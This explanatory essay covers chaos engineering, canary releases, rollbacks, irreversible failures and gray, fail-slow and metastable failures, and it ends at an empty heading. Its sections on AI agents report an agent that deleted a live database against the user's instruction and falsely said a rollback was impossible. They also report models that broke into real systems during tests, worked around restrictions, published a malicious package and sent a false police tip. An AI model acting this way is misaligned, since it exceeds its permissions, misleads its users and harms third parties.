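Engineers can't be sure that a backup server or a fallback will work, because these rarely run. In chaos engineering, they inject failures into a running system, within limits, to test how it responds. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, cite researchers who attributed 92% of the catastrophic system failures they studied to software that mishandled a minor error. If that is typical, engineers could find many serious weaknesses by causing small errors themselves.

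### From Chaos Monkey to controlled experiments

Chaos Monkey's random shutdowns led Netflix's engineers to design services that survive the loss of any one server, and Netflix went on to test larger failures. Once a month, in an exercise called Chaos Kong, it simulated the loss of an entire Amazon region. Netflix could not switch off Amazon's data centers, so its engineers redirected traffic to other regions and watched what happened. They also wrote a tool that made chosen requests between services slow down or fail.

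Basiri and colleagues at Netflix turned this experience into a general procedure. Engineers choose a measurable output that represents normal behavior and predict that a failure will not change it. They then cause the failure for one group of users and compare that group's output with a control group's. Netflix uses the number of videos users start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern. Processor load is a poorer choice because it can rise without any user noticing. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of how practitioners describe the method, found that normal behavior, a prediction and realistic events were the most common elements of those descriptions.

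Netflix runs its experiments on the live service because it can't build a full copy, and because real customers and their devices behave differently from simulated ones. Some failures appear only when programs interact, so tests of each program alone can miss them. In one case at Netflix, a service briefly returned an error, and a cache stored it and returned it to later requests.

Google holds annual drills called Disaster and Recovery Testing (DiRT). Its engineers cause real outages to check that systems respond as expected and to find weaknesses before they lead to an uncontrolled outage.

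### One experiment, step by step

By 2019 Netflix had automated much of this work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. The engineers predict that people can still start videos when the service fails.

The platform picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% as a control group. If 180 servers normally handle these requests, it adds two servers for each group. It then makes every call to the bookmarks service fail for the experimental group only. Netflix's main monitoring data can be five minutes old, so a separate program counts successful and failed video starts every second. The platform ends the experiment early if it detects too much harm.

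Netflix keeps its traffic figures private, so suppose that users start 1,000 videos a second. Each group then starts about 600 a minute. The engineers decide to stop the experiment as soon as the experimental group falls 120 starts behind the control group within any minute. The two groups typically differ by about 35 starts a minute by chance, so the risk of a false alarm in any minute is well under 1%.

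If the failure blocks all playback, the experimental group falls behind by ten starts a second and the experiment stops after about 12 seconds. By then, 120 video starts have failed, compared with 12,000 if the same failure had hit everyone. With a 99.99% target over 30 days, those 120 failures use about 0.05% of the error budget.

A failure that blocks only 2% of starts would probably not trigger the rule that stops the experiment. But after an hour, the experimental group would have about 720 fewer starts out of 36,000, while chance alone typically produces a difference of around 270. Netflix therefore also runs a more careful statistical comparison at the end.

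Netflix also limits experiments to weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are at work, and to a combined 5% of the traffic in any region. It runs none while it is moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

### What Netflix found

The automated experiments found several wrongly set time limits, and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, engineers added a delay of about 900 milliseconds to a call. The program had a fixed number of workers (threads), and the delayed calls occupied all of them, so for a while it returned only its fallback answer. With the usual ten workers, a program can make 500 calls a second if each takes 20 milliseconds, but only about 11 if each takes 900. The remedy was to make the program give up on slow calls sooner.

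Netflix found some of these mistakes without running an experiment. To automate the tests, its engineers had to collect every program's settings in one place, which made the inconsistent time limits easy to see.

Few teams used the platform regularly when they had to set up their own experiments. A central team began generating experiments automatically, but had to check each apparent weakness before passing it on. That team wrote the published account, which reports weaknesses the experiments found but does not measure whether Netflix had fewer outages as a result.

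### Choosing which failures to combine

Perrow's normal accidents arise from several failures together, and the number of possible combinations grows too fast to test them all. A system with 100 points that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures, about 3.9 million groups of four and 2^100 combinations in total. At one experiment a second, trying every combination would take about 4 × 10^22 years. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) estimate that the Netflix request that loads the app's opening screen has roughly 2^100 combinations.

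The order of events can also matter. *SequenceFI* (2026) counts 207,600 candidate tests for sequences of just three events in one sample application and 4.04 million in another.

Engineers can try combinations of failures at random, but most will be harmless or redundant. They can also rely on experts to choose the combinations, but Alvaro and Tymon object in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that such experts are scarce and expensive, and that much of what they know about a system exists only in their heads.

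Lineage-driven fault injection chooses which combinations of failures to test by working backwards from a success. Suppose a request for a list of films passes through a gateway and gets the list from a cache. The method records both components and breaks them one at a time. Breaking the gateway makes the request fail, but breaking the cache does not, because a second service rebuilds the list using a database. The method records this backup, then breaks the cache together with the second service, and then the cache together with the database. It has now tried four of the 15 possible combinations. The other 11 either cannot prevent the success or add needless failures to a combination already tried.

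Netflix ran just under 200 experiments to cover the combinations of faults that the method proposed for the app's opening screen. These experiments revealed 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching, several of which required more than one fault.

The method depends on a reliable record of which requests succeeded. Some Netflix programs returned a success code even when the user saw an error, so the engineers used reports from viewers' devices. Some injected faults also stopped the devices from reporting, so the engineers treated a missing report as a failure. *FastFI* (2026) adds that a result for one kind of request may not hold for another kind that calls the same service, so reusing old results to save time can lead to wrong conclusions.

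### What a passed test shows

A passed test is evidence only that the system can handle the failure engineers injected. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system kept working. Later it had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, a kind of failure the experiment had not covered. Lineage-driven testing can find combinations of faults that nobody thought of, but only among the faults its tools can inject.

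Small experiments can also miss failures that occur only at full scale. Losing a cache that answers 90% of reads multiplies the database's traffic by ten, but disabling it for only 1% of users adds just 9%, which the database can probably handle. Amazon could therefore have passed a small experiment like this shortly before the cache failure that took down its website. Exercises such as Chaos Kong come closer to testing a full-scale failure, but at a higher risk to customers.

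A small experiment can also miss a failure that affects few people. In the bookmarks example, suppose one brand of television accounts for 0.1% of video starts and can't play anything when the service fails. The experimental group would lose 36 starts in an hour, far fewer than the usual chance difference of 270. Netflix could include more users of rare devices, but it has been reluctant to expose them to more risk. Netflix can count errors instead, but a single device that keeps retrying can produce many of them, so it had to substantially raise its error threshold for stopping experiments.

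Passing results also go out of date. Netflix changes its software and settings hundreds of times a day, and any change can invalidate an earlier result, so Basiri and colleagues recommend repeating experiments automatically.

How much an industry can test this way depends on how much harm a failed test would do. Aviation uses detailed simulators with live data because a live test would endanger passengers. The US nuclear Navy holds live drills two or three days a week. Jeff Stevenson, the former submarine engineer whom Google interviewed, describes them as "actually breaking real stuff but with control parameters." Where no live test is acceptable, engineers have to look for hazards by analysis.

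### The Workday test that reached live data

A test can harm customers even when engineers mean to keep it away from them. Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll and timekeeping, maintains a recovery site in case its main systems fail. On November 13, 2026, during weekly maintenance checks, programs at the recovery site unexpectedly connected to live databases and left data inconsistent, according to a company notice quoted in Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026). Workday took systems offline at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern time and said it had restored service by 11 a.m. the next day, almost 18 hours later.

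Employees couldn't clock in, see their pay or request time off. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday, but the company has not said how many lost service. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) says the recovery programs wrote to the live databases, which is more specific than the notice. Hochstein found no public report from Workday. Hochstein also helped write Netflix's papers on chaos engineering.

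Workday's test was not a chaos experiment, because nobody meant to disturb the live service. Netflix expects its experiments to affect customers and limits how many. Workday relied on keeping two sites apart, and when that separation failed, the harm was not confined to 1% of users. Ending the test would still have left the data inconsistent.

### Breaking AI agents on purpose

Researchers now use fault injection on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a database. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simulates failures that agents would meet in real use, and claims to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls.

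In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 100 tasks in more than 29,000 runs. They dropped, delayed, duplicated or corrupted messages between agents, or removed part of the content. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. That rate does not measure how often agent teams fail in ordinary use, because the faults in those runs were injected on purpose.

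Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for teams that worked in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchies. Most of the flat teams' advantage came when one agent handed its evidence to another that checked it or made a decision. If that message was lost, a flat team could often get the evidence another way. As with backup servers, this protection failed when the same fault affected every route.

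In matched runs, switching to a flat team rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) likewise concludes that scale does not provide fault tolerance.

Agents also complicate the choice of which faults to inject. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that agents behave differently depending on how the same error reaches them, so a test that delivers it in only one way may miss a weakness. Ordinary software often protects against repeated actions by making them idempotent, which means that repeating them has no further effect. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), a fault-injection study of agents' actions, argues that this is not enough. For example, an agent that wrongly believes an order has failed might place it with a different shop, where the first shop's protection against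 duplicates does not apply.

A chaos experiment on live agents would also need a stopping rule, which depends on noticing failures quickly. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures with complete detection records gave no immediate signal. When part of a message was missing, the share was 76.2%, because the receiving agent could still read the message and carry on. At that rate, an experiment that stops after ten visible failures would have caused about 42 in total. If the agents were sending payments, some of the 32 unnoticed failures could be payments to the wrong people.

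## Reversing bad changes, and failures that cannot be reversed

Engineers end a chaos experiment by removing the fault they injected. They can end many real outages the same way, by rolling back a recent change. But a rollback restores only the software. If the faulty version deleted customers' records or sent out payments, restoring the old version will not recover the data or the money.

### Releasing a change in stages

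Treynor Sloss gave no breakdown for his estimate that changes cause about 70% of Google's outages, but Google later published figures that fit it. Its *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers incidents from 2010 to 2017, lists a new version of a program as the trigger in 37% of cases, new configuration settings in 31% and hardware in 2%.

Google's *Canarying Releases* explains how to release software changes with less risk. An automated system builds the program, tests it and installs it on a small part of the service, called the canary. The rest of the service keeps the old version and acts as a control group. Engineers compare the two for a set time, then either extend the new version to more users or roll it back.

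Suppose a new version fails 20% of requests. If a canary receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. For a service with 10 million requests a day, a fault that takes 30 minutes to notice and undo would cause about 2,100 failures in the canary, compared with 42,000 if the new version had received all the traffic. Such a small rise in errors barely shows on a graph of the whole service, so engineers need separate error rates for the old and new versions. Google also warns against replacing the whole service and comparing it before and after, because something else may have changed in the meantime.

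Google recommends judging a canary by a few measures, perhaps a dozen at most, starting with the service level indicators. Error rates and response times work well. Processor use works poorly, as it does in chaos experiments, and after enough false alarms operators start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

If the canary does worse than the control group, software can roll it back without waiting for a person. *Canary Release* credits IMVU, an online social network, with pioneering a system that monitors business figures and reverts a release after a statistically significant drop. Other industries also automate responses when people would be too slow. Dan Sheridan, the former nuclear safety consultant, told Google about a British rule of thumb that a nuclear plant must handle automatically anything that needs a response within 30 minutes.

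In a staged rollout, a version that passes the canary goes to progressively larger groups, such as 10% of users, then half, then everyone. Engineers can also use a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users. They install the new code switched off, turn it on for a few people, and can turn it off again in seconds without reinstalling anything. But flags accumulate, and twenty independent flags allow more than a million combinations of settings, too many to test.

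There is little evidence on how many outages these methods prevent. Waze, the navigation company owned by Google, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which promotes a tool that Google helped build. If changes cause 70% of incidents at Waze, as at Google, canaries would fail to prevent almost two-thirds of the incidents caused by changes, even by this favorable estimate.

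### What a small canary can miss

A canary, like a small chaos experiment, can miss a rare fault. Suppose a new version harms one request in 100,000, and the service receives 10 million requests a day. A canary that receives 1% of the traffic handles 100,000 requests a day, so it harms one request a day on average. The chance that it harms none in a day is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%. Engineers would have to run the canary for three days to reduce that chance to 5%.

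A staged rollout that spends one day at each step would almost certainly cause some harm on the second day:

| Share of traffic | Requests in the day | Expected harmful events | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 50 | Negligible |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 100 | Negligible |

Someone still has to recognize the harm. If the old version already produces similar errors in one request in 10,000, the canary would have ten a day without the fault, with typical chance variation of about three. The fault raises the daily count from ten to eleven. The extra errors would take about 40 days to add up to twice the typical variation in the total, and few companies would wait that long.

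If each harmful event is a page that fails to load, the company can fix the fault later. If each one deletes a customer's account, a full release would delete 100 accounts a day, and even the canary would delete one. A canary limits how many people suffer irreversible harm, but it reveals the fault only by harming some people.

Frequent releases leave less time for each canary. Google strongly advises running one at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A team that releases 20 times a day therefore has at most 72 minutes for each canary. In that time a 1% canary would handle about 5,000 requests, and the fault in the example would have a 95% chance of causing no harm. The team could enlarge the canary, but then a serious fault would reach more people.

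The canary and the control group may also share a database. If the new version writes bad records that both groups then read, both do equally badly and the comparison shows no difference. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour can miss them. Others take effect only after the canary has ended.

### More changes, many written by AI

AI tools let developers produce changes faster, which puts pressure on all of these checks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to revise its testing and rollback capacity.

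DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the most recent large survey, asked nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 what share of their changes degraded the service and needed a repair. About 26% put it between 8% and 16%, and another 38% put it higher. Only 21% said they usually restored service within an hour of a failed change, and just over half said they did so within a day. A rollback can take minutes, so many teams either cannot roll back or take a long time to find out that they should.

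In DORA's 2025 survey, respondents who relied more on AI reported releasing more changes, but also more failed releases and unplanned fixes. The previous year's survey had associated AI use with slower delivery, and also with more failures. DORA tested whether failures matter less when AI helps developers fix them quickly, and found no sign that they do. Teams with unstable releases had worse products and more burnout, whether or not they used AI heavily.

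Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, attribute the pattern to faster development exposing weaknesses later in the process. Teams with loosely coupled systems and quick feedback gain from AI, while teams with tightly coupled systems gain little or nothing. This resembles Perrow's argument, but the survey, like DORA's 2022 one, relies on self-ratings and cannot establish the cause. It is also becoming dated, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode that changes code without close supervision, and DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI now writes more than half of merged code (code accepted into the shared version).

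More recent figures differ on the size of the problem, and most come from companies that sell tools to software teams. Faros (2026) reports that incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%. DX reports a much milder effect. Among the organizations it tracks, the share of changes that fail commonly varies by three percentage points around a typical 4%, and DX thinks AI has amplified this variation but did not cause it.

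CircleCI (2026) found in February that 70.8% of automated builds and tests on teams' main code succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. By August the rate had recovered from that low, according to Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026). A failed build usually stops a bad change before it reaches users, so these rates don't measure whether outages became more common.

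Even a small rise in the failure rate matters when the number of changes grows. A cost calculator from DORA (2026) uses the planning assumption that failures rise from 5% to 6% of changes after a company adopts AI, according to InfoQ (2026). Under that assumption, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would go from 5 failed changes a month to 12.

Companies have responded by relying more on canaries and rollbacks. At CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for food delivery, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary, as do more than 95% of releases for the most critical services. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, present this as protection against bad AI-written code, though careful human review had so far kept quality from falling. DORA found that AI use was associated with better team performance where people used rollbacks often, but it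 adds that rollbacks do not themselves make releases more stable. A rollback limits the harm from a bad release, provided that the harmful effects end when the release is withdrawn.

### What a rollback leaves behind

That condition nearly always holds for a service that only answers questions or shows pages, because a user whose search failed can search again. The condition does not hold when the fault has changed something that restoring the old version of the software cannot undo.

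Lost data is the most familiar case. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other developers' code, was repairing a spare copy of its database and mistakenly ran a deletion command on the main one. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes. GitLab restored the database from a copy that was six hours old. The stored code was safe, but customers lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Returning to an earlier version of the software would not have recovered the data, because the software had correctly carried out the engineer's command.

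Corrupted data can be harder to repair than deleted data because good and bad records are mixed together. Suppose a faulty version runs for two hours and garbles 1% of the 100,000 orders placed in that time. Restoring the copy from before the release would remove the 1,000 bad orders along with 99,000 good ones. Engineers instead have to find and correct the bad orders one group at a time, while customers continue to place new ones.

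A rollback also has to reach the machines that need it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million computers by hand would take over two million hours.

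CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but sent this kind of file to everyone at once. It has since started releasing these files in stages too. If 1% of the affected computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed. Repairing that many by hand would still be a lot of work, so computers that run such software also need a way to start from the last version that worked.

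A rollback can enlarge a loss, as it did at Knight Capital, a trading firm that first estimated its loss at $440 million. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an abandoned function, and the eighth server still had that function. When orders with the flag arrived on August 1, 2012, that server began sending orders to the market without stopping.

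Knight's engineers thought the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so the old function started on those servers too. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The commission put the loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a correct rollback after five minutes would have avoided most of the loss, but the trades already made would still have cost around $50 million.

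The engineers had restored old code in a situation it was not written for. Restoring old code can also fail when the new version has changed the format of a database and the old version cannot read the new records. Engineers avoid this by first releasing a version that can read both formats and changing the records later. They remove support for the old format only when they are sure they will not need to go back.

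Disclosing data is harder to reverse than deleting it, because the company does not control the copies. For several months up to February 2017, a bug at Cloudflare caused some web pages to include fragments of other customers' data, such as passwords and private messages. After a Google researcher reported the bug, Cloudflare used a flag to switch off the main feature responsible within 47 minutes. Another affected feature was so old that it had no flag, and engineers needed a few more hours to write one.

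By then, search engines had stored some of the leaked fragments. Cloudflare worked with them to remove the copies they found, but could not know who else had kept any. Customers could replace leaked passwords, but could not undo the exposure of private messages that someone had already read. At its worst, the bug affected about one request in 3.3 million, and the pages loaded normally, so it would hardly have shown up in an error budget.

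Providers of cloud-served AI have withdrawn model updates that made answers worse and returned users to the earlier model. A provider that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot stop people from running copies they have already downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model, and some posted it again.

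### Defenses, and where they fail

Engineers can design some of these actions to be reversible. With soft deletion, the system hides a deleted record and erases it only after a waiting period, such as 30 days. Until then, a mistaken deletion can be undone by making the record visible again. Soft deletion does not help when a program overwrites a record, and companies also need a way to erase data permanently, since privacy laws can require it.

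That second route caused an outage at Atlassian, which makes the project management software Jira. In April 2022 its staff meant to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. One team gave another the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, and the deletion script ran in its permanent mode. In 23 minutes it deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Atlassian's normal soft deletion would have been easy to undo, and the company later promised to apply it to all its systems. A safer script would also limit permanent deletion to data that had already been hidden for some time.

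A delay before a destructive step works only if someone who would object knows about it. In 2023 Google employees left one field blank while setting up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The blank field gave the cloud a fixed term of one year, and Google's software automatically deleted it when the term ended in May 2024. Google normally notifies customers before deletions they have asked for, but nobody had asked for this one, so UniSuper had no warning. In another case, nobody at Google stopped a mistaken cut to a program's quota during its grace period. No practical canary would have run long enough to reveal UniSuper's problem.

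UniSuper recovered partly because it kept backups with another provider, though its more than 600,000 members could not use their accounts for about a week. Backups protect against the widest range of mistakes, but they can fail unnoticed until someone needs them. GitLab had several methods of backup and replication, but its regular database backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and its email system had rejected the warnings. GitLab recovered most of its data from a six-hour-old copy that an engineer had happened to make for a test. Without it, GitLab would have had to use one about a day old.

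A second live copy of a database usually repeats a deletion within moments, so it cannot replace a backup. Even a good backup is slow to use if nobody has practiced the right kind of recovery. Atlassian had working backups and had tested restoring data, but not restoring hundreds of individual customers into a system that others were still using. Some customers waited two weeks. A useful test restores the data the way a real accident would require, and measures how long that takes and how much recent work is missing. With one backup a day, an accident at a random moment loses 12 hours of work on average.

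Where an action cannot be undone, engineers may be able to offset it, as when a shop refunds a customer it has charged twice. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long process into steps and writing a compensating transaction for each, which counteracts the step if a later one fails. For example, if a travel site has booked a flight but cannot book the hotel, it cancels the flight.

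A refund returns the money but does not undo a rent payment that bounced in the meantime. Compensation also depends on other people's cooperation, which Knight Capital could not get. The exchanges canceled its trades in only six stocks, because the buyers and sellers on the other side had relied on the trades. Correcting a false message can fail too, since the recipient may have already acted on it or may never read the correction.

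The remaining defense is to have a person approve an irreversible action. Navy submariners used three people to open a valve for this reason. But approval helps only if the approver checks the thing that is wrong. At Atlassian, another employee had reviewed the script under the company's normal procedure, but had checked how it would delete things and not whether the identifiers belonged to apps or whole sites. At GitLab, the command would have been harmless on the server where the engineer meant to run it, so a colleague who saw only the command would have had no reason to object.

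People also stop looking closely when almost every request is fine. If a reviewer receives 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is a serious mistake, a serious mistake will arrive about once every 50 working days. Companies can reduce this problem by requiring approval only for irreversible actions, but they have to know in advance which actions those are.

### AI agents that act on outside systems

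An AI agent that can run commands, send messages or fill in forms can quickly do most of the irreversible things described so far. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for its users. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

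The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The rollback worked because Replit hosted the database on its own platform and kept earlier copies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised automatic separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These are better safeguards than Lemkin's instruction, which depended on the agent following it, because an agent cannot delete a live database it has no access to.

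The separation between tests and the real world can also fail, as it did at Workday. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

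One of the models also published a malicious software package in a public repository. Removing a package stops new downloads, but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps a copy, as with leaked data and published weights. A provider also cannot use its own backups to restore a stranger's computer. It has to tell the owner what happened and help with the repair, which requires an accurate record of everything the agent did.

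*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes further unintended actions, this time on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access is a stronger response than a rollback, because an earlier model with the same access might have made similar mistakes.

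In one of those cases, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it apparently did no harm, but a more convincing tip could have sent detectives to an innocent person. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called unacceptable. A 30-day recovery period would have ended before anyone knew about the error.

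An advantage of serving a model from the cloud is that the provider can revert or stop it before it makes another mistake. Doing so does not recall messages the model has already sent or restore files it has deleted, and the damage may be on systems the provider cannot inspect. If an agent takes one harmful action in 100,000 and a canary performs 100,000 actions a day, the provider should expect about one harmful action a day. If it needs 60 days to notice the first, it should expect about 60 in total, even if the new model never leaves the canary.

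## Finding slow, hidden and self-sustaining failures

Rollbacks and spare servers help only after a person or program detects a problem. A server that stops completely is easy to detect because it no longer answers, and other machines can then send its work elsewhere. Many designs rely on the fail-stop assumption, that every part either works correctly or stops completely. But a part can also keep running while it fails some users, works at a fraction of its normal speed or makes arithmetic errors. A service can even stay overloaded for hours when none of its parts is broken.

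### When health checks pass and users see errors

A health check is an automatic test of whether a component works. The simplest kind listens for a heartbeat, a short message that a machine sends every few seconds to show that it is running. If the program that answers users gets stuck but the program that sends heartbeats keeps running, the monitoring system counts the server as healthy and keeps sending it requests, so users get errors.

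*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes many such cases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines a gray failure as a problem that at least one of a system's users, whether a person or another program, observes but the system's own monitoring does not. The paper calls this mismatch differential observability. Because the monitoring system also starts repairs, users can suffer for a long time before repairs begin.

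In one case, a faulty driver left some customers' virtual machines (rented computers simulated in software) with severe network problems. Azure's central manager still received the virtual machines' heartbeats through a program on the same physical machine, a route that bypassed the broken connection, so no repair began until a customer complained.

Extra equipment can make gray failures more common. If a network switch crashes, traffic is routed around it, but if it silently loses some data, other machines usually keep sending traffic through it. Suppose a search sends messages to 50 servers, each through one of ten switches chosen at random, and waits for all the replies. The search has a 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, chance of using any given switch, so one bad switch can delay nearly every search. If each switch is bad 0.1% of the time, about 1.0% of searches use a bad one. With 20 switches,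 about 1.8% do.

Automatic repair can also spread the damage. One Azure storage server ran short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The program kept sending more data until the server crashed, restarted and crashed again. Azure then removed the server, which put more pressure on the others, and they began to fail in the same way.

Huang and colleagues recommend checking several signs of a system's health and sending test traffic that resembles what users send. In the virtual machine case, counters of network traffic inside the machines dropped soon after the fault began, so monitoring them could have revealed it early. Test traffic, though, adds load to a system that may already be performing poorly, and no provider can test everything its customers do. Combining reports from many machines helps locate faults that can't be identified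 from one machine alone.

The paper attributes most cloud incidents to gray failure but gives no count. Li and Huang (2024) made much the same argument in a conference talk, *Gray Failure*, using case studies from Azure, so the problem persisted seven years later.

### Hardware that slows down

Hardware can also keep working correctly but far too slowly. Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues (2018), in *Fail-Slow at Scale*, collected 114 reports of such faults from 14 companies, universities and national laboratories. Every major type of hardware appeared in the reports, including disks, memory, processors and network equipment. Some reports gave more than one cause, so the causes add up to 125:

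| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device errors and wear | 45 | A worn drive has to read the same data several times |
| Firmware (software built into a device) | 21 | A batch of drives stops responding for seconds at a time |
| Surroundings | 20 | Fans running at full speed shake the disks |
| Temperature | 12 | A clogged air filter overheats a switch, which loses 10% of its traffic |
| Configuration | 10 | A wrong setting slows the processors |
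| Power | 8 | A dead power supply leaves processors at half speed |
| Unknown | 9 | Operators replace the part without finding the cause |

Many slowdowns begin as errors that a device corrects by itself. For example, a memory chip repairs a damaged bit, or a network card resends lost data. This works well while errors are rare, but as they become common, the device spends more of its time on corrections. Because the device hides the errors, operators see only that something is slow.

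One slow part can hold up many healthy ones. In one report, a network card that slowed from a billion bits a second to a thousand slowed down a whole cluster of 100 machines. Tasks waiting for the card filled task slots on the other machines, so new tasks could not start. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, one slow network card cut a 30-machine cluster's output from 170 jobs an hour to one job an hour within four hours.

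Engineers took months to find 23% of the faults, weeks to find 18%, days to find 11%, hours to find 10% and minutes to find 1%. The reports gave no time for the other 37%. Where the time is known, about two-thirds of the faults took weeks or months to find. The cause often lay outside the slow device. One manufacturer spent months failing to reproduce a fault at sea level because the hardware slowed down only at high altitude. Elsewhere, an operator rocking in an office chair repeatedly knocked drives out of the storage cluster behind it.

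These figures come from engineers who remembered the incidents because they were severe, so long searches are probably overrepresented. Each institution also reported a given cause only once, however often it occurred. The study shows that slow hardware can be very hard to find, but its data can't be used to estimate how common slow hardware is.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Gray and fail-slow failures have a faulty part that engineers can eventually find and replace, but a metastable failure may not. Nathan Bronson and three colleagues set out the general model in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

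In the metastable failure model, a service is stable if its load is low enough that it recovers by itself from any temporary overload. At higher loads it is vulnerable. It still works normally, but a trigger such as a traffic surge can start a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded. Once the loop can continue without the trigger, the service is in a metastable failure state. It stays busy but does very little useful work until something breaks the loop.

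Companies often run services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache that answers 90% of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

Repairing the cache may not end the overload. A typical application caches an answer after getting it from the database, but the overloaded database responds so slowly that the request times out before the answer arrives. The cache therefore stays empty, which keeps the database overloaded. To be sure of recovering, engineers have to cut traffic below 300 requests a second, a tenth of normal, until the cache refills.

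Retries can create a similar trap without a cache. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and receives 80. Each client waits two seconds for an answer and then tries again, up to three times. Answers normally arrive at once, so nobody retries. Then a short surge leaves 300 requests in the queue. New requests now wait three seconds, so clients give up and send them again. Once every answer is late, each request reaches the server four times:

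| Situation | New requests per second | Attempts per request | Total load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 80 | 1 | 80 | Normal service |
| After the surge has ended | 80 | 4 | 320 | Still overloaded |
| Engineers refuse some requests | 50 | 4 | 200 | Still overloaded |
| Engineers refuse more | 24 | 4 | 96 | The queue begins to shrink |
| After the queue has cleared | 80 | 1 | 80 | Normal service |

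New requests must fall below 100/4, or 25 a second, before the server can catch up. Engineers therefore have to turn away more than two-thirds of the load that the server handled easily a few minutes earlier.

The server stays trapped because, like the servers of the overloaded online shop, it spends its time on answers nobody is waiting for. If all 100 answers a second reached clients who still wanted them, the backlog would shrink by 20 a second, because only 80 new clients arrive each second. A server that checks the age of each request and quickly discards expired ones can therefore recover even while clients keep retrying.

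Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, show that a simple queue without retries can't get stuck like this, because it eventually empties if it can serve requests faster than they arrive. They then simulated a server with retries that could handle ten requests a second and normally received 9.5. A surge to 20 a second lasted 200 seconds, and the queue was still full ten minutes after it ended.

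Reducing new requests to eight a second let the simulated server recover quickly. With three retries, the calculation above would have required fewer than 2.5 a second. That calculation assumes the worst case, in which every request uses all its retries, so staying under its limit guarantees recovery but can mean turning away more users than necessary.

### How often it happens

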